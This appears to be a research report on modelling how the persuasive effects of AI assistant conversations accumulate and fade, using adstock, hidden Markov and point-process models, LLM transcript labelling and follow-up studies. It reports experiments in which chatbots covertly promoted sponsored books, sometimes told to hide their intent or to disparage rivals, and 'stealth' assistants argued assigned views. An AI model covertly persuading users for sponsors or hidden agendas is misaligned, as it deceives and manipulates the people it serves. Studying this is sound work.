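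Park and colleagues fixed the variance of the shocks at 1 instead of estimating it. This choice determines how readily the model attributes a purchase to something other than touches. They also sampled buyers more often than other customers during fitting, since otherwise the algorithm might have converged before processing a purchase. This makes purchases look more common than they are. The ranking of customers may still be right, but the probabilities could be too high without a correction.

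The model also has no separate baseline for each customer. Everyone in a demographic segment shares the same c and φ, so the model still averages over people who forget at different rates. Netzer, Ebbes and Bijmolt (2016), in *Hidden Markov Models in Marketing*, warn that ignoring lasting differences between customers can make carryover appear where there is none. If some people are always keen on insurance, they will click in March and buy in April, and a model with one baseline may attribute the purchase to a lasting effect of the click.

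Weekly ratings from an assistant's users would correct the model's estimate of each user's state far more often than rare purchases do, and repeated ratings from the same person would help separate a high baseline from a lasting effect.

### Stages instead of a sliding scale

In the Dynamic Propensity Model, a person's propensity always drifts back towards the same baseline. A hidden Markov model replaces the continuous scale with a few distinct stages, such as "not interested", "comparing" and "ready to buy". It has three sets of probabilities: those of starting in each stage, of moving from one stage to another in each period, and of taking each observable action while in a given stage. "Markov" means that the next stage depends only on the current one.

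Netzer and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who prefers either brand A or brand B. Someone who prefers A has a 70% chance of still preferring it next period, and someone who prefers B has an 80% chance of staying with B. A purchase is imperfect evidence of preference, because people who prefer A buy it 80% of the time and people who prefer B buy A 10% of the time. In the long run, 40% of customers prefer A. If a customer buys A, the probability that they prefer it rises from 40% to 84% by Bayes' rule.

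Market totals could not distinguish this model from adstock. If p is the share of customers who prefer A, the share in the next period is 0.7p + 0.2(1−p), or 0.2 + 0.5p. A campaign that raises the share by 10 points leaves an increase of 5 points after one period and 2.5 after two, as adstock would with φ = 0.5. But here the increase shrinks because some people switch back, not because each person's preference gradually fades. Individual histories are needed to tell the two apart.

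The stages let an analyst separate lasting effects from passing ones. Netzer and colleagues explain that an analyst can let a touch change the probability of moving to another stage, where the customer may stay for a long time, or let it change only what the customer does in the current period. An analyst can also make a stage absorbing, meaning that nobody leaves it. If one conversation convinced Nadia for good, an absorbing stage would describe her better than a propensity that declines each week.

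The effect of a touch can also depend on the customer's stage. In Abhishek's *Media Exposure through the Funnel* (2014), a hidden Markov model of a car launch, display ads mainly acted early, by moving people out of a disengaged state. *Trade-offs in Online Advertising* (2019) uses the same kind of model to study how the effectiveness of display ads and the annoyance they cause vary with the customer's stage. In the Dynamic Propensity Model, by contrast, a given kind of touch adds the same amount to the propensity of everyone in a segment.

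This flexibility requires more parameters. A model with three stages has six separate transition probabilities and one with five has twenty, even before any of them depends on touches. The researcher also has to choose the number of stages and name them, and a name such as "comparing" is an interpretation of a pattern in behaviour.

An ordinary hidden Markov model also doesn't account for how long someone has been in a stage. In such a model, a person who came round to electric cars last week is as likely to change their mind as one who has favoured them for years. In *Detecting User Exits from Online Behavior*, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022) modelled visitors to Digitec Galaxus, a large Swiss online retailer, and let the chance of leaving a stage depend on the time already spent in it. They found one stage of goal-directed shopping and two of browsing, and people tended to stay longer in one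 of the browsing stages. Their model detected 18 more of every 100 exits without a purchase than earlier models did. Those stages lasted for a few page views, so it is unclear whether the same approach would suit opinions held for months.

### When one touch leads to the next

The Dynamic Propensity Model takes the list of touches as given. In reality, one touch can bring about another, as when an ad prompts a search. Self-exciting point processes, also called Hawkes processes, model the timing of events in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. Xu, Duan and Whinston (2014), in *Path to Purchase*, extended the idea to several kinds of event that excite one another. Leaving out a term for past purchases, their rate for events of kind k is:

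λ_k(t) = μ_k + Σ a_jk e^(−δ_j(t − t_j))

The baseline rate μ_k differs from person to person. The sum runs over all the person's earlier clicks. A click of kind j at time t_j immediately raises the rate of events of kind k by a_jk, and the increase then fades at rate δ_j. Purchases are one of the kinds of event, so the same equation covers both clicks and purchases.

Xu and colleagues fitted the model to 12,000 users of an electronics manufacturer's website, who made 17,051 ad clicks and 457 purchases in three months of 2008. The effect of a click on a search ad faded at a rate of 34 per day, a half-life of 29 minutes, and the effect of a click on a display ad had a half-life of 21 minutes. Dividing a_jk by δ_j gives the average number of further events that one click directly causes. A search click led to 0.084 more search clicks and 0.018 purchases, while a display click led to 0.002 purchases.

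Display ads appeared somewhat more effective when Xu and colleagues included the later clicks those ads prompted. The usual measure, which credits only the last click before a purchase, gave display ads a conversion rate of 0.20%, while the full model estimated a 0.25% probability of a purchase within a day of a display click. On 1,000 users in the following month, the model's squared error in predicting purchases was 23% lower than a logistic regression's. Most of the gain over a model without any excitation came from modeling how clicks led to more clicks of the same kind. Allowing different kinds of clicks to excite one another improved predictions only slightly.

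A half-life of half an hour is much shorter than the day or so in the insurer's records or the weeks that analysts report for market totals. The products and touches differ, but so do the units of time, which are exact timestamps, days and weeks. Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that grouping events into longer periods biases estimates of how long advertising's effects last. Applying any of these retention rates to conversations with an assistant would therefore be unwise.

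Point processes also change the estimate of what would have happened without a particular touch. In *A Graphical Point Process Framework for Understanding Removal Effects in Multi-Touch Attribution*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2023) distinguish a direct effect, which removes only that touch, from a total effect, which also removes later customer-initiated touches that might not have happened without it. Suppose each of Nadia's conversations about cars prompts an average of 0.5 more. Her first conversation then accounts for an average of two conversations, including itself (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). If every conversation has the same direct effect, measuring only the first one's direct effect would miss half of its influence.

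These models also have limitations. In the version by Xu and colleagues, clicks can only raise the rate of later events, so the model cannot represent a customer becoming annoyed. Each person has their own baseline rate, but it stays constant over the three months. Such a model would tend to treat each of Nadia's ten questions about electric cars as a cause of the next, although her failing car prompted them all. Tao and colleagues describe the links in their model as Granger causality, which means that one kind of event helps to predict another, whether or not it causes it.

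## Defining touches, doses and outcomes for an AI assistant

Anyone who fits a carryover model to transcripts has to decide which conversations count as touches, how large a dose each one delivers and which outcome they are expected to affect. An insurer can count its emails without reading them, but identifying an assistant's touches requires reading the conversations, because an assistant can discuss a subject without taking a side, or make an argument while the user is asking about something else.

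### Three ways to count one log

Suppose Nadia talks with her assistant once a week for six weeks. A touch could be any conversation that mentions electric cars, one in which the assistant takes a side, or one in which it names a particular car.

| Week | Conversation | On the topic | Takes a side | Names a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nadia asks what home charging costs, and the assistant lists typical prices | Yes | No | No |
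| 2 | She plans a holiday, and the assistant remarks that an electric car would make the drive cheaper | Yes | For | No |
| 3 | She asks whether to replace her old car, and the assistant argues for an electric one | Yes | For | No |
| 4 | She asks for the range of three electric cars, and the assistant lists the figures | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | She asks which of the three to buy, and the assistant recommends one | Yes | For | Yes |
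| 6 | She asks about long winter drives, and the assistant advises keeping a petrol car | Yes | Against | No |
| | Number of touches | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| | Adstock at the end of week 6 | 3.69 | 2.72 | 1.44 |
| | Estimated β, in points per touch | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.9 |

The last two rows assume a weekly retention rate of 0.8 and a final rating seven points above Nadia's baseline, so the sensitivity, β, is seven divided by the adstock. If the advice against an electric car in week 6 counts as −1, which seems right, the adstock for taking a side falls from 2.72 to 0.72 and β rises to 9.7. The same log and rating can therefore give a sensitivity from 2 to 10 points.

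In real logs, the number of touches depends even more on how a touch is defined. In the field experiment on universal basic income, Velez and colleagues counted about 18 conversations per person that gave the assistant an opening to raise the subject. The stealth assistant mentioned it in 11% of these and argued its assigned side in only 1.2 conversations per person. Counting openings therefore gives about fifteen times as many touches as counting arguments. Some replies were hard to classify because the assistant often acknowledged the benefits of a basic income before arguing against it.

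For beliefs, the most useful definition of a touch is probably a conversation in which the assistant takes a side, with a plus or minus sign for the direction. Neutral explanations can also change people's beliefs, so they could have a separate coefficient, as Park and colleagues gave each kind of marketing contact its own. It also makes sense to separate touches the user asked for from those the assistant volunteered, since Nadia's questions partly reflect what she was already considering.

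Counting only praise would miss many of a product's touches. In the book-shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so the association may not be causal, but a conversation that disparages every rival should still count as a touch for the remaining product.

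### Labelling transcripts with a language model

Researchers can't read millions of conversations, so a language model has to do most of the labelling. They write a codebook that defines each label, give it to the model with each transcript, and compare the model's labels with human ones on a sample. For the book-shopping transcripts, two researchers developed a list of eleven sales tactics. Three language models checked every book description for each tactic, and the researchers counted a tactic only if all three models found it. The average precision (the share of the models' positive labels that matched the human labels) was 0.91, and the average recall (the share of human-labelled cases that the models found) was 0.92.

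Requiring agreement reduces false positives, but one model's oversight is then enough to lose a real case. Such misses can do more damage than they appear to. If labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome, the estimated effect of a yes-or-no touch is:

estimated β = (1 − FDR − FOR) × β

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of flagged conversations that are not touches. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of unflagged conversations that are touches.

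Suppose 1,000 people have one conversation each, and 100 of these conversations are touches that raise ratings by an average of 10 points. The model flags 55 conversations, of which 50 are touches. Although its precision is 91%, the estimated β is 8.6 points instead of 10, because 5 of the 55 flagged conversations are not touches (an FDR of 9.1%) and 50 of the 945 unflagged conversations are (an FOR of 5.3%).

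If the model tends to miss the more persuasive touches, so that those it catches move people by 8 points and those it misses by 12, the estimate falls to 6.6. The error in the cumulative total is proportionally larger, because the analyst multiplies a low β by too few touches. The 100 touches produced 1,000 points of movement in total, but the analyst calculates only 365 from the labelled data.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) found this pattern in 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements. A language model labelled which jobs were remote, and a regression estimated how much more those jobs paid. The model rarely labelled a non-remote job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid more than the ones it caught. It tended to miss long advertisements that mentioned remote work only in the middle or at the end. Using the model's labels, the regression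 estimated that remote jobs paid about 9% more, but the corrected figure was about 15%. More data would not have helped, because the errors came from the labels. In 200 resampled data sets, the 95% confidence interval never contained the correct value.

An argument that an assistant makes late in a long conversation would be easy to miss in the same way, and a person who is still talking by then may be unusually open to it. Missed touches can also distort φ. If the labels include Nadia's conversation in week 3 but not the one in week 5, her rating will seem to last without another touch, and the model's estimate of the retention rate will be too high.

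To correct such errors, researchers usually compare human and machine labels on a random sample. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, estimates how far the labelling errors shift the regression coefficient in that sample and subtracts that shift from the estimate for the full dataset. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that when the true effect was zero, uncorrected regressions on machine labels still found an effect 30% to 38% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. One correction method restored the 5% rate with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, however, using the human labels alone gave the best balance of errors.

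Researchers can also get more from the same human labels by keeping the model's probability that a conversation is a touch instead of rounding it to yes or no. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that this choice affects how precise the corrected estimate is.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, combine at least three imperfect labellers instead of using human labels. Their method assumes that the labellers err independently once the analyst accounts for the true label and features of the text, such as its difficulty. This assumption may not hold for stealth persuasion, because the models may all miss the same subtle arguments.

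Farahat's audit seems better suited to transcripts. Two readers apply a written rule to samples of flagged and unflagged records without knowing the outcome. For Nadia's log, they would have to judge each conversation before seeing her ratings, because a reader who knows her rating jumped may look harder for an argument. Most of the effort has to go into the unflagged conversations, where touches are rare and hard to find.

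### Measuring the dose

The simplest method counts each conversation as one dose, which gives the passing remark in week 2 the same weight as the full argument in week 3. Minutes are easy to log but include time when the user is away from the screen. Word counts are better if the analyst includes only words on the subject. In the basic-income experiment, the sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words in stealth conversations and 212 in overt ones.

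Factual claims are harder to count, but they have the closest known link to changes in attitude. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used one language model to extract every specific claim from an assistant's messages and another to sort the claims into six types. In its first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI system that argued against it. The standard conversation contained about 1,226 words and 26 claims and lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. A concise version with 588 words and 18 claims lowered it by 13.8 points, but the difference between the two versions was not clear. An AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning lowered belief by only 3.8 points.

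So words are a poor measure of dose when they carry no evidence, and beyond some point extra claims may add little. A Hill curve with S = 1 can represent this, with d as the number of claims:

g(d) = d / (d + K)

If five claims produce half the maximum effect (K = 5), the concise conversation would have 93% of the effect of the standard one. The experiment could not have reliably detected a gap that small, because it was only likely to detect differences of about 6 points or more. Its result is therefore compatible with strong saturation but doesn't establish it.

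The number of turns may also matter a little. In a second experiment with 903 people, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single tailored message by 11.8, and a chat on an unrelated topic by 1.4.

The number of claims is a less promising measure of dose when the outcome is an action. In the petition experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, and the one based on information about the issue had the smallest effect. Since such different strategies had fairly similar effects, it may be good enough to count the conversations that ask for the action.

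### Choices, ratings and actions

Propensity can't be observed directly, so the model needs a measurement equation that links it to something a person says or does. The right equation depends on the kind of answer.

A belief rating from 0 to 100 is close to a continuous quantity. The usual equation is Gaussian, meaning that the rating equals propensity plus normally distributed noise:

r(t) = p(t) + noise

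This puts propensity p in rating points. It works less well near the ends of the scale, where it can predict a rating of 105. It also assumes the noise is the same size throughout, but the standard deviation of ratings in Costello and colleagues' standard condition rose from 15.6 before the conversation to 24.6 after it, partly because they admitted only people who started at 50 or above.

A product choice is yes or no and needs a logistic equation like the one in the Dynamic Propensity Model:

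Pr(choose) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(p(t) − c)))

The threshold c is the propensity at which the person has a 50% chance of choosing the product, and b sets how steeply the probability rises near c.

Some outcomes come in ordered steps. Nadia might refuse to consider an electric car, consider one, book a test drive or place an order. A five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" works the same way. An ordinal equation gives each boundary between steps its own threshold:

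Pr(step k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(p(t) − c_k)))

Suppose b is 0.2 and the boundary between refusing and considering is at 45. If Nadia's propensity rises from 40 to 50, the probability that she refuses to consider an electric car falls from 73% to 27%. This model has an advantage over treating the steps as the numbers 1 to 4 because it doesn't assume that they are equally far apart.

A donation involves deciding whether to give and how much. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) analysed 1,017 fundraising dialogues, of which 53.6% ended in a donation. The mean donation was $2.17 across all dialogues and $4.05 among donors. An assistant could raise the overall mean by persuading more people to give or by persuading the same people to give more. Distinguishing these effects requires a logistic equation for whether someone gives and a separate equation for the amount.

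In the petition experiments, effects on people's attitude ratings were uncorrelated with effects on their actions. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while behaviour shifted mainly among those who did. The lack of correlation is uncertain because one study had only 15 conditions and the other eight, but it would be safer to estimate a separate β for each outcome, and perhaps a separate propensity, than to assume that one propensity drives both.

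### When the survey becomes a touch

Weekly ratings would show how propensity changes over time, but answering the same question every week can change the answers. The question may prompt people to think about a subject they would otherwise have ignored. Nadia might ask her assistant about electric cars because the survey reminded her of them, in which case the survey has created a touch. People may also remember last week's answer and repeat it to appear consistent, which would make their ratings too stable and the estimate of φ too high.

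Velez and colleagues asked participants in every group the same basic-income question each week. If being asked affects all groups equally, comparing the groups cancels out the effect, although it would still affect each group's trend. The effect would not cancel out if it differed between groups, for instance if the weekly question made people in the stealth group notice what their assistant was doing.

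Some evidence suggests that a little extra reflection doesn't change belief ratings much. Costello and colleagues had some participants rate their belief before explaining the evidence for it and others afterwards. The average ratings were 82.5 and 80.5, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But each participant did this in one sitting, so the result is weak evidence about months of surveys. A better test would randomly assign people to receive the question either every week or only at the start and end, then compare their final ratings.

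### The adapted model

For one person and one topic, a model for conversations could have two hidden states, trust w and propensity p:

w(t) = ρw(t−1) + ηq(t) + ν(t)

p(t) = μ + φ[p(t−1) − μ] + [β + λw(t−1)] × Σ z_j g(d_j) + γe(t) + ε(t)

The sum runs over the touches in week t. For touch j, z_j is +1 if the assistant argues for the product, belief or action and −1 if it argues against it, and g(d_j) is the saturating function of the touch's dose. Between touches, φ sets how fast propensity returns to the person's own baseline μ. Following Park and colleagues' suggestion, the model includes outside information e(t), such as a price cut, a news report or a failing car, with effect γ. The shocks ν(t) and ε(t) cover everything else.

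Trust, w, is measured relative to the average user's level, so someone with w = 0 has sensitivity β. Trust depends on the user's experiences, q(t), with the assistant on any subject, such as getting a good recipe or an invented reference. It probably changes more slowly than opinions on a single topic, so ρ should be higher than φ. If ρ is 0.98 a week and φ is 0.8, half of a change in trust remains after about 34 weeks, and half of a change in propensity remains after about three.

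Suppose β is 12.5 points and K is 5 claims. Nadia's 20-claim conversation in week 3 then adds 12.5 × 20/25, or 10 points. The one-claim remark in week 2 adds 2.1 points. If her trust is one point above average and λ is 2, the week 3 conversation adds 11.6 points instead of 10.

That value of λ is a plausible guess. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the effect of the conversation was 2.1 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. This finding compares different people, so it doesn't show that Nadia becomes easier to persuade when her own trust rises.

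A touch counts immediately, unlike in Park and colleagues' model, because a user may ask the assistant for advice and buy within a few minutes. If the gaps between conversations vary, φ should be raised to the power of the gap in weeks. The effect of each conversation still saturates separately before the effects are added, which may overstate the effect of repeated claims. The model also treats the touches as given, although users help determine which touches occur.

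No single data set could supply all the parameters.

| Parameter | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|
| β, effect of a touch | Ratings before and after a randomly assigned conversation |
| K, saturation of the dose | Random assignment to conversations with different numbers of claims |
| φ, retention of propensity | Ratings at several delays after an assigned conversation |
| λ, effect of trust on sensitivity | Trust ratings before an assigned conversation |
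| ρ and η, changes in trust | Repeated trust ratings, and random variation in the assistant's quality |
| μ, personal baseline | Several ratings before the first touch |
| γ, outside information | Dated records of events outside the conversations |
| b and c, link to choices | Ratings and choices from the same people |

Transcripts alone show the touches and doses but give little direct evidence of their effect. A single follow-up survey gives a rough estimate of φ if decay is geometric. The late follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how much of the effect remained by then, but not how quickly the rest faded.

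Frequent ratings also help separate real changes from noise. If Nadia marks 60 by mistake one week, her next rating should return to its earlier level. If a news report moved her to 60, her next rating should still be somewhat above that level.

### What the book experiments measure

The experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* give unusually clear estimates of β for a product. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books they saw were sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked with one of five leading language models. Because sponsorship was random, people choosing without regard to it would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

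| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book (95% interval) | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% (18.3–26.5) | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% (22.5–31.2) | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% (56.4–65.9) | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% (50.6–60.4) | 35.1% |
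| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% (35.9–45.5) | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The labels and warning roughly doubled detection accuracy, but participants chose sponsored books only 5.7 percentage points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the intent made promotion harder to notice and less effective, though still much more effective than placement alone. The first three conditions ran in January 2026 and the last two in February, so comparisons between the January and February conditions depend on the samples being similar.

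Each touch is a whole shopping session, and the outcome is which book a person picks after agreeing to pick one. In a logistic model, β is the difference in the log-odds of picking a sponsored book when a chatbot persuades rather than only placing sponsored books first. β is 1.46 for open-ended persuasion, 1.23 with the labels and 0.63 with concealment.

That is different from wanting a book at all. When the researchers offered a dollar instead of the book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear differences between groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group. In the adapted model, that drop is a response to outside information, because too little time had passed for much forgetting. Participants believed they would receive the book they chose, but logistical problems later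 led the researchers to pay them its price instead.

These figures can't be used to estimate φ. Each person chose in the same session as the persuasion, and the whole study took a median of about 11 minutes. With only one period, adstock is A(1) = x(1), which does not depend on φ. The researchers list the single session as a limitation and note that repeated sessions could build either trust or scepticism.

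If people had to wait four weeks after the persuasive chat before choosing, the estimated β implies that 55% would pick a sponsored book at a weekly retention rate (φ) of 0.95. At a rate of 0.5, 29% would, barely more than with neutral placement. Both rates fit the published results equally well, so estimating φ would require making some participants wait before they choose.

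## How fast the effect of one conversation fades

Several teams have surveyed people again between ten days and ten months after a conversation with an AI. If the retention rate is constant, each follow-up gives a half-life for the effect, but these half-lives differ so much that the rate probably isn't constant.

### Ten months after a policy argument

The longest follow-up is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of their four experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals, and participants talked with either an AI system or a human, chosen at random. The AI systems were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

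Ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points out of 100, professional canvassers by 6.9, the top performers in an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they reached only 9.7.

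The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, which suggests that false claims persuade people too.

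The evidence that the claims themselves persuade people is indirect, because the limit also made the AI's messages shorter and slower. If the claims do persuade people, each additional one has less effect as their number grows. The 25 extra claims added about 0.17 points each, whereas in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where conversations averaged only about five claims, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points.

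In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back. From the three policy experiments, 2,782 people, about 69%, rated the proposals again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. With a constant retention rate, the half-life of the AI's effect is:

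10 × ln 0.5 / ln(1.9/12.9) = 3.6 months

That corresponds to a weekly retention rate of 0.96. The confidence interval implies a half-life of between about two and five months. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because some people came back after only five months. Participants held about four conversations each, mostly on different proposals, but some discussed the same proposal in more than one experiment. A little of the 1.9 points may come from a second conversation. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up (publish a plan for it in advance).

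In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than those who had chatted about something neutral. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and the AI had no detectable effect on what they gave.

With a half-life of 3.6 months, about 9 of the 21.3 pence should have remained. The follow-up would probably have detected that, because it compared the AI with human canvassers almost as precisely as the original experiment had. Perhaps the effect on donations fades faster than the effect on attitudes, or people who gave the first time felt they had done their share. The effect on attitudes may also fade faster in the first few months than a half-life of 3.6 months implies.

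### Faster fading over shorter delays

Follow-ups after a few weeks suggest faster fading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, which implies a half-life of about 3 to 3.5 weeks. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments in which chatbots promoted election candidates, reports an initial shift of 2 to 3 points out of 100, with roughly a third left a month later. That implies a half-life of about 2.7 weeks.

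Velez and colleagues ran a shorter experiment before their eight-week field experiment, in which stealth persuasion had little effect. For nine days in July 2026, they paid 4,423 people to discuss social media and mental health with an assistant. They randomly assigned each person either a version that argued social media is good for mental health or one that gave a balanced account.

The persuasive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and 0.101 remained three weeks later:

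3 × ln 0.5 / ln(0.101/0.168) = 4.1 weeks

This half-life is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the decline runs from zero to about 85% of the initial effect, so the half-life could be little more than a week, or the effect may not have faded. This experiment was not preregistered either.

A constant half-life of four weeks is hard to reconcile with the ten-month result. Over ten months, or almost eleven half-lives, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to 0.007. Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points, and even the bottom of their interval, 0.4, is more than fifty times the predicted value.

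### Studies that found no fading

In some studies the effect had not measurably faded. The best known is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it for about eight minutes. In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that discussed a neutral topic.

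Belief had not risen significantly after ten days or after two months. The upper end of the 95% interval was a rise of 2.3 points in two months, which corresponds to a half-life of about nine months for the effect. An effect of 12.7 points remained even when Costello and colleagues assumed that the 14% of participants who did not return had gone all the way back to their original belief. The effect may have lasted because the AI answered the particular evidence on which each person based their belief.

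The other two studies are weaker evidence. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether talking with an AI makes people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect was 0.187 scale points both immediately afterwards and two weeks later. However, the confidence interval for the change includes a loss of 0.091, about half the effect, so the data are also compatible with a half-life of only two weeks.

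*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* is based on 53 young people in Hong Kong, 47 of whom returned after about two weeks. They rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, and a chatbot then argued for a different view of some of those acts. When it argued for leniency, ratings were 0.50 points lower immediately afterward and 0.67 points lower two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed in moral terms were also lower, by 0.03 and then 0.20 points. Subtracting these declines leaves a drop of 0.47 points both times, although the paper, using the unadjusted figures, describes the effect as growing.

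| Study | Delay | Share of effect left | Half-life at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI chatbots can persuade voters* | 1 month | About a third | 2.7 weeks |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36–42% | 3–3.5 weeks |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% | 4.1 weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 10 months | 14% | 3.6 months |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 2 months | About 100% | No fading detected |
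| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | 2 weeks | 102% | No fading detected |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | 2 weeks | About 100% | No fading detected |

Among the studies that detected fading, the one with the longest delay gives by far the longest half-life, as you would expect if effects fade quickly at first and then slowly. The conspiracy experiment clearly does not fit this pattern.

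### Different studies, or two speeds of fading?

The difference in half-lives may only reflect differences between the studies. Velez and colleagues recruited American voters. Many people encounter social media every day, whereas some of the British policy proposals may rarely have come up again. The timing of the first measurement also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues asked for a rating as soon as the conversation ended, but Velez and colleagues used a weekly survey, which some people may have answered days later, after part of the effect had faded.

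This explanation works less well for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which also measured British political opinions. If an effect fades at a constant rate and 42% of it remains after one month, only 0.02% would remain after ten months.

The alternative is that part of the effect fades within weeks and the rest lasts. If L is the lasting share and φ is the weekly retention rate of the remainder, then:

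effect after t weeks = β[(1 − L)φ^t + L]

The ten-month result suggests that L is about 0.15. To match the social media experiment, φ must then be 0.8, which gives the fast part a half-life of about three weeks. With these values, 59% of the effect remains after three weeks, 47% after a month and 15% after ten months. The 47% is somewhat above the 36% to 42% that researchers measured, but much closer than the estimate from either constant rate. If a conversation moves Nadia by 10 points, 5 points remain after four weeks and 1.5 after ten months.

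The formula would also explain why the follow-up detected no effect on donations. It predicts that 3.4 pence of the original 21.3-pence effect would remain after four and a half months, which the follow-up could easily have missed.

The lasting part may fade too, only more slowly. A more general version gives it a retention rate of its own:

effect after t weeks = β[(1 − L)φ₁^t + Lφ₂^t]

In a carryover model, this means adding two adstocks of the same touches, one that shrinks quickly, with weight 1 − L, and one that shrinks slowly, with weight L. No one has yet measured φ₂ for conversations with an AI. Measuring it would take another survey well after the fast part is gone.

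Research on political advertising gives a reason to expect the effect of a conversation to fade at two speeds. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways of forming an opinion. Some people, when asked, put together an opinion from whatever they remember, so a message stops influencing them once they forget it. Others adjust an overall judgement as they hear each message and store the result, which can outlast their memory of the reasons.

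Hill and colleagues matched television advertising to interviews with about 12,000 people before the 2000 US presidential election. They estimated that an advertisement's effect had a half-life of about four days, but some of the effect lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 elections for governor and Congress, they estimated a half-life of one to two days and found no lasting effect. The advertisements were not randomly assigned, so other campaign activity could have influenced these estimates, although the researchers tried to control for it.

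*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised experiment that found equally rapid fading. The researchers worked with the Texas governor's re-election campaign to randomise when advertisements started in 18 media markets. According to J-PAL's summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, the governor's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements aired. The effect on opinion the following week was −0.17 points.

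The effects of a conversation seem to last much longer than those of a television advertisement, perhaps because conversations require more thought. A participant has to read the AI's arguments and reply to them, while a viewer can ignore an advertisement.

Some of the effect that fades quickly may not be persuasion. Just after a conversation, people may give the rating they think the researchers want, or one that fits what they have just typed. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain this way. That is a good reason to think the 1.9 points that lasted were persuasion, but it barely applies to the 11 points that disappeared.

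The formula also describes only an average. It would hold if Nadia permanently kept 1.5 of her 10 points, or if she had about a one in seven chance of keeping all 10 and otherwise drifted back to 40. Ordinary noise in people's ratings makes these two cases hard to tell apart.

### Why two surveys cannot show the shape

Many curves can pass through two measurements. The next table shows three that fit the ten-month result of Hackenburg and colleagues. The first has a constant rate of fading, and the second is the formula with a lasting 15%. The third is a power curve, in which the effect after t weeks is 12.9 × (1 + t)^(−0.5), so the fading keeps slowing.

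| Time since conversation | Constant rate | Fast part plus lasting part | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 1 month | 10.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 months | 7.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 months | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

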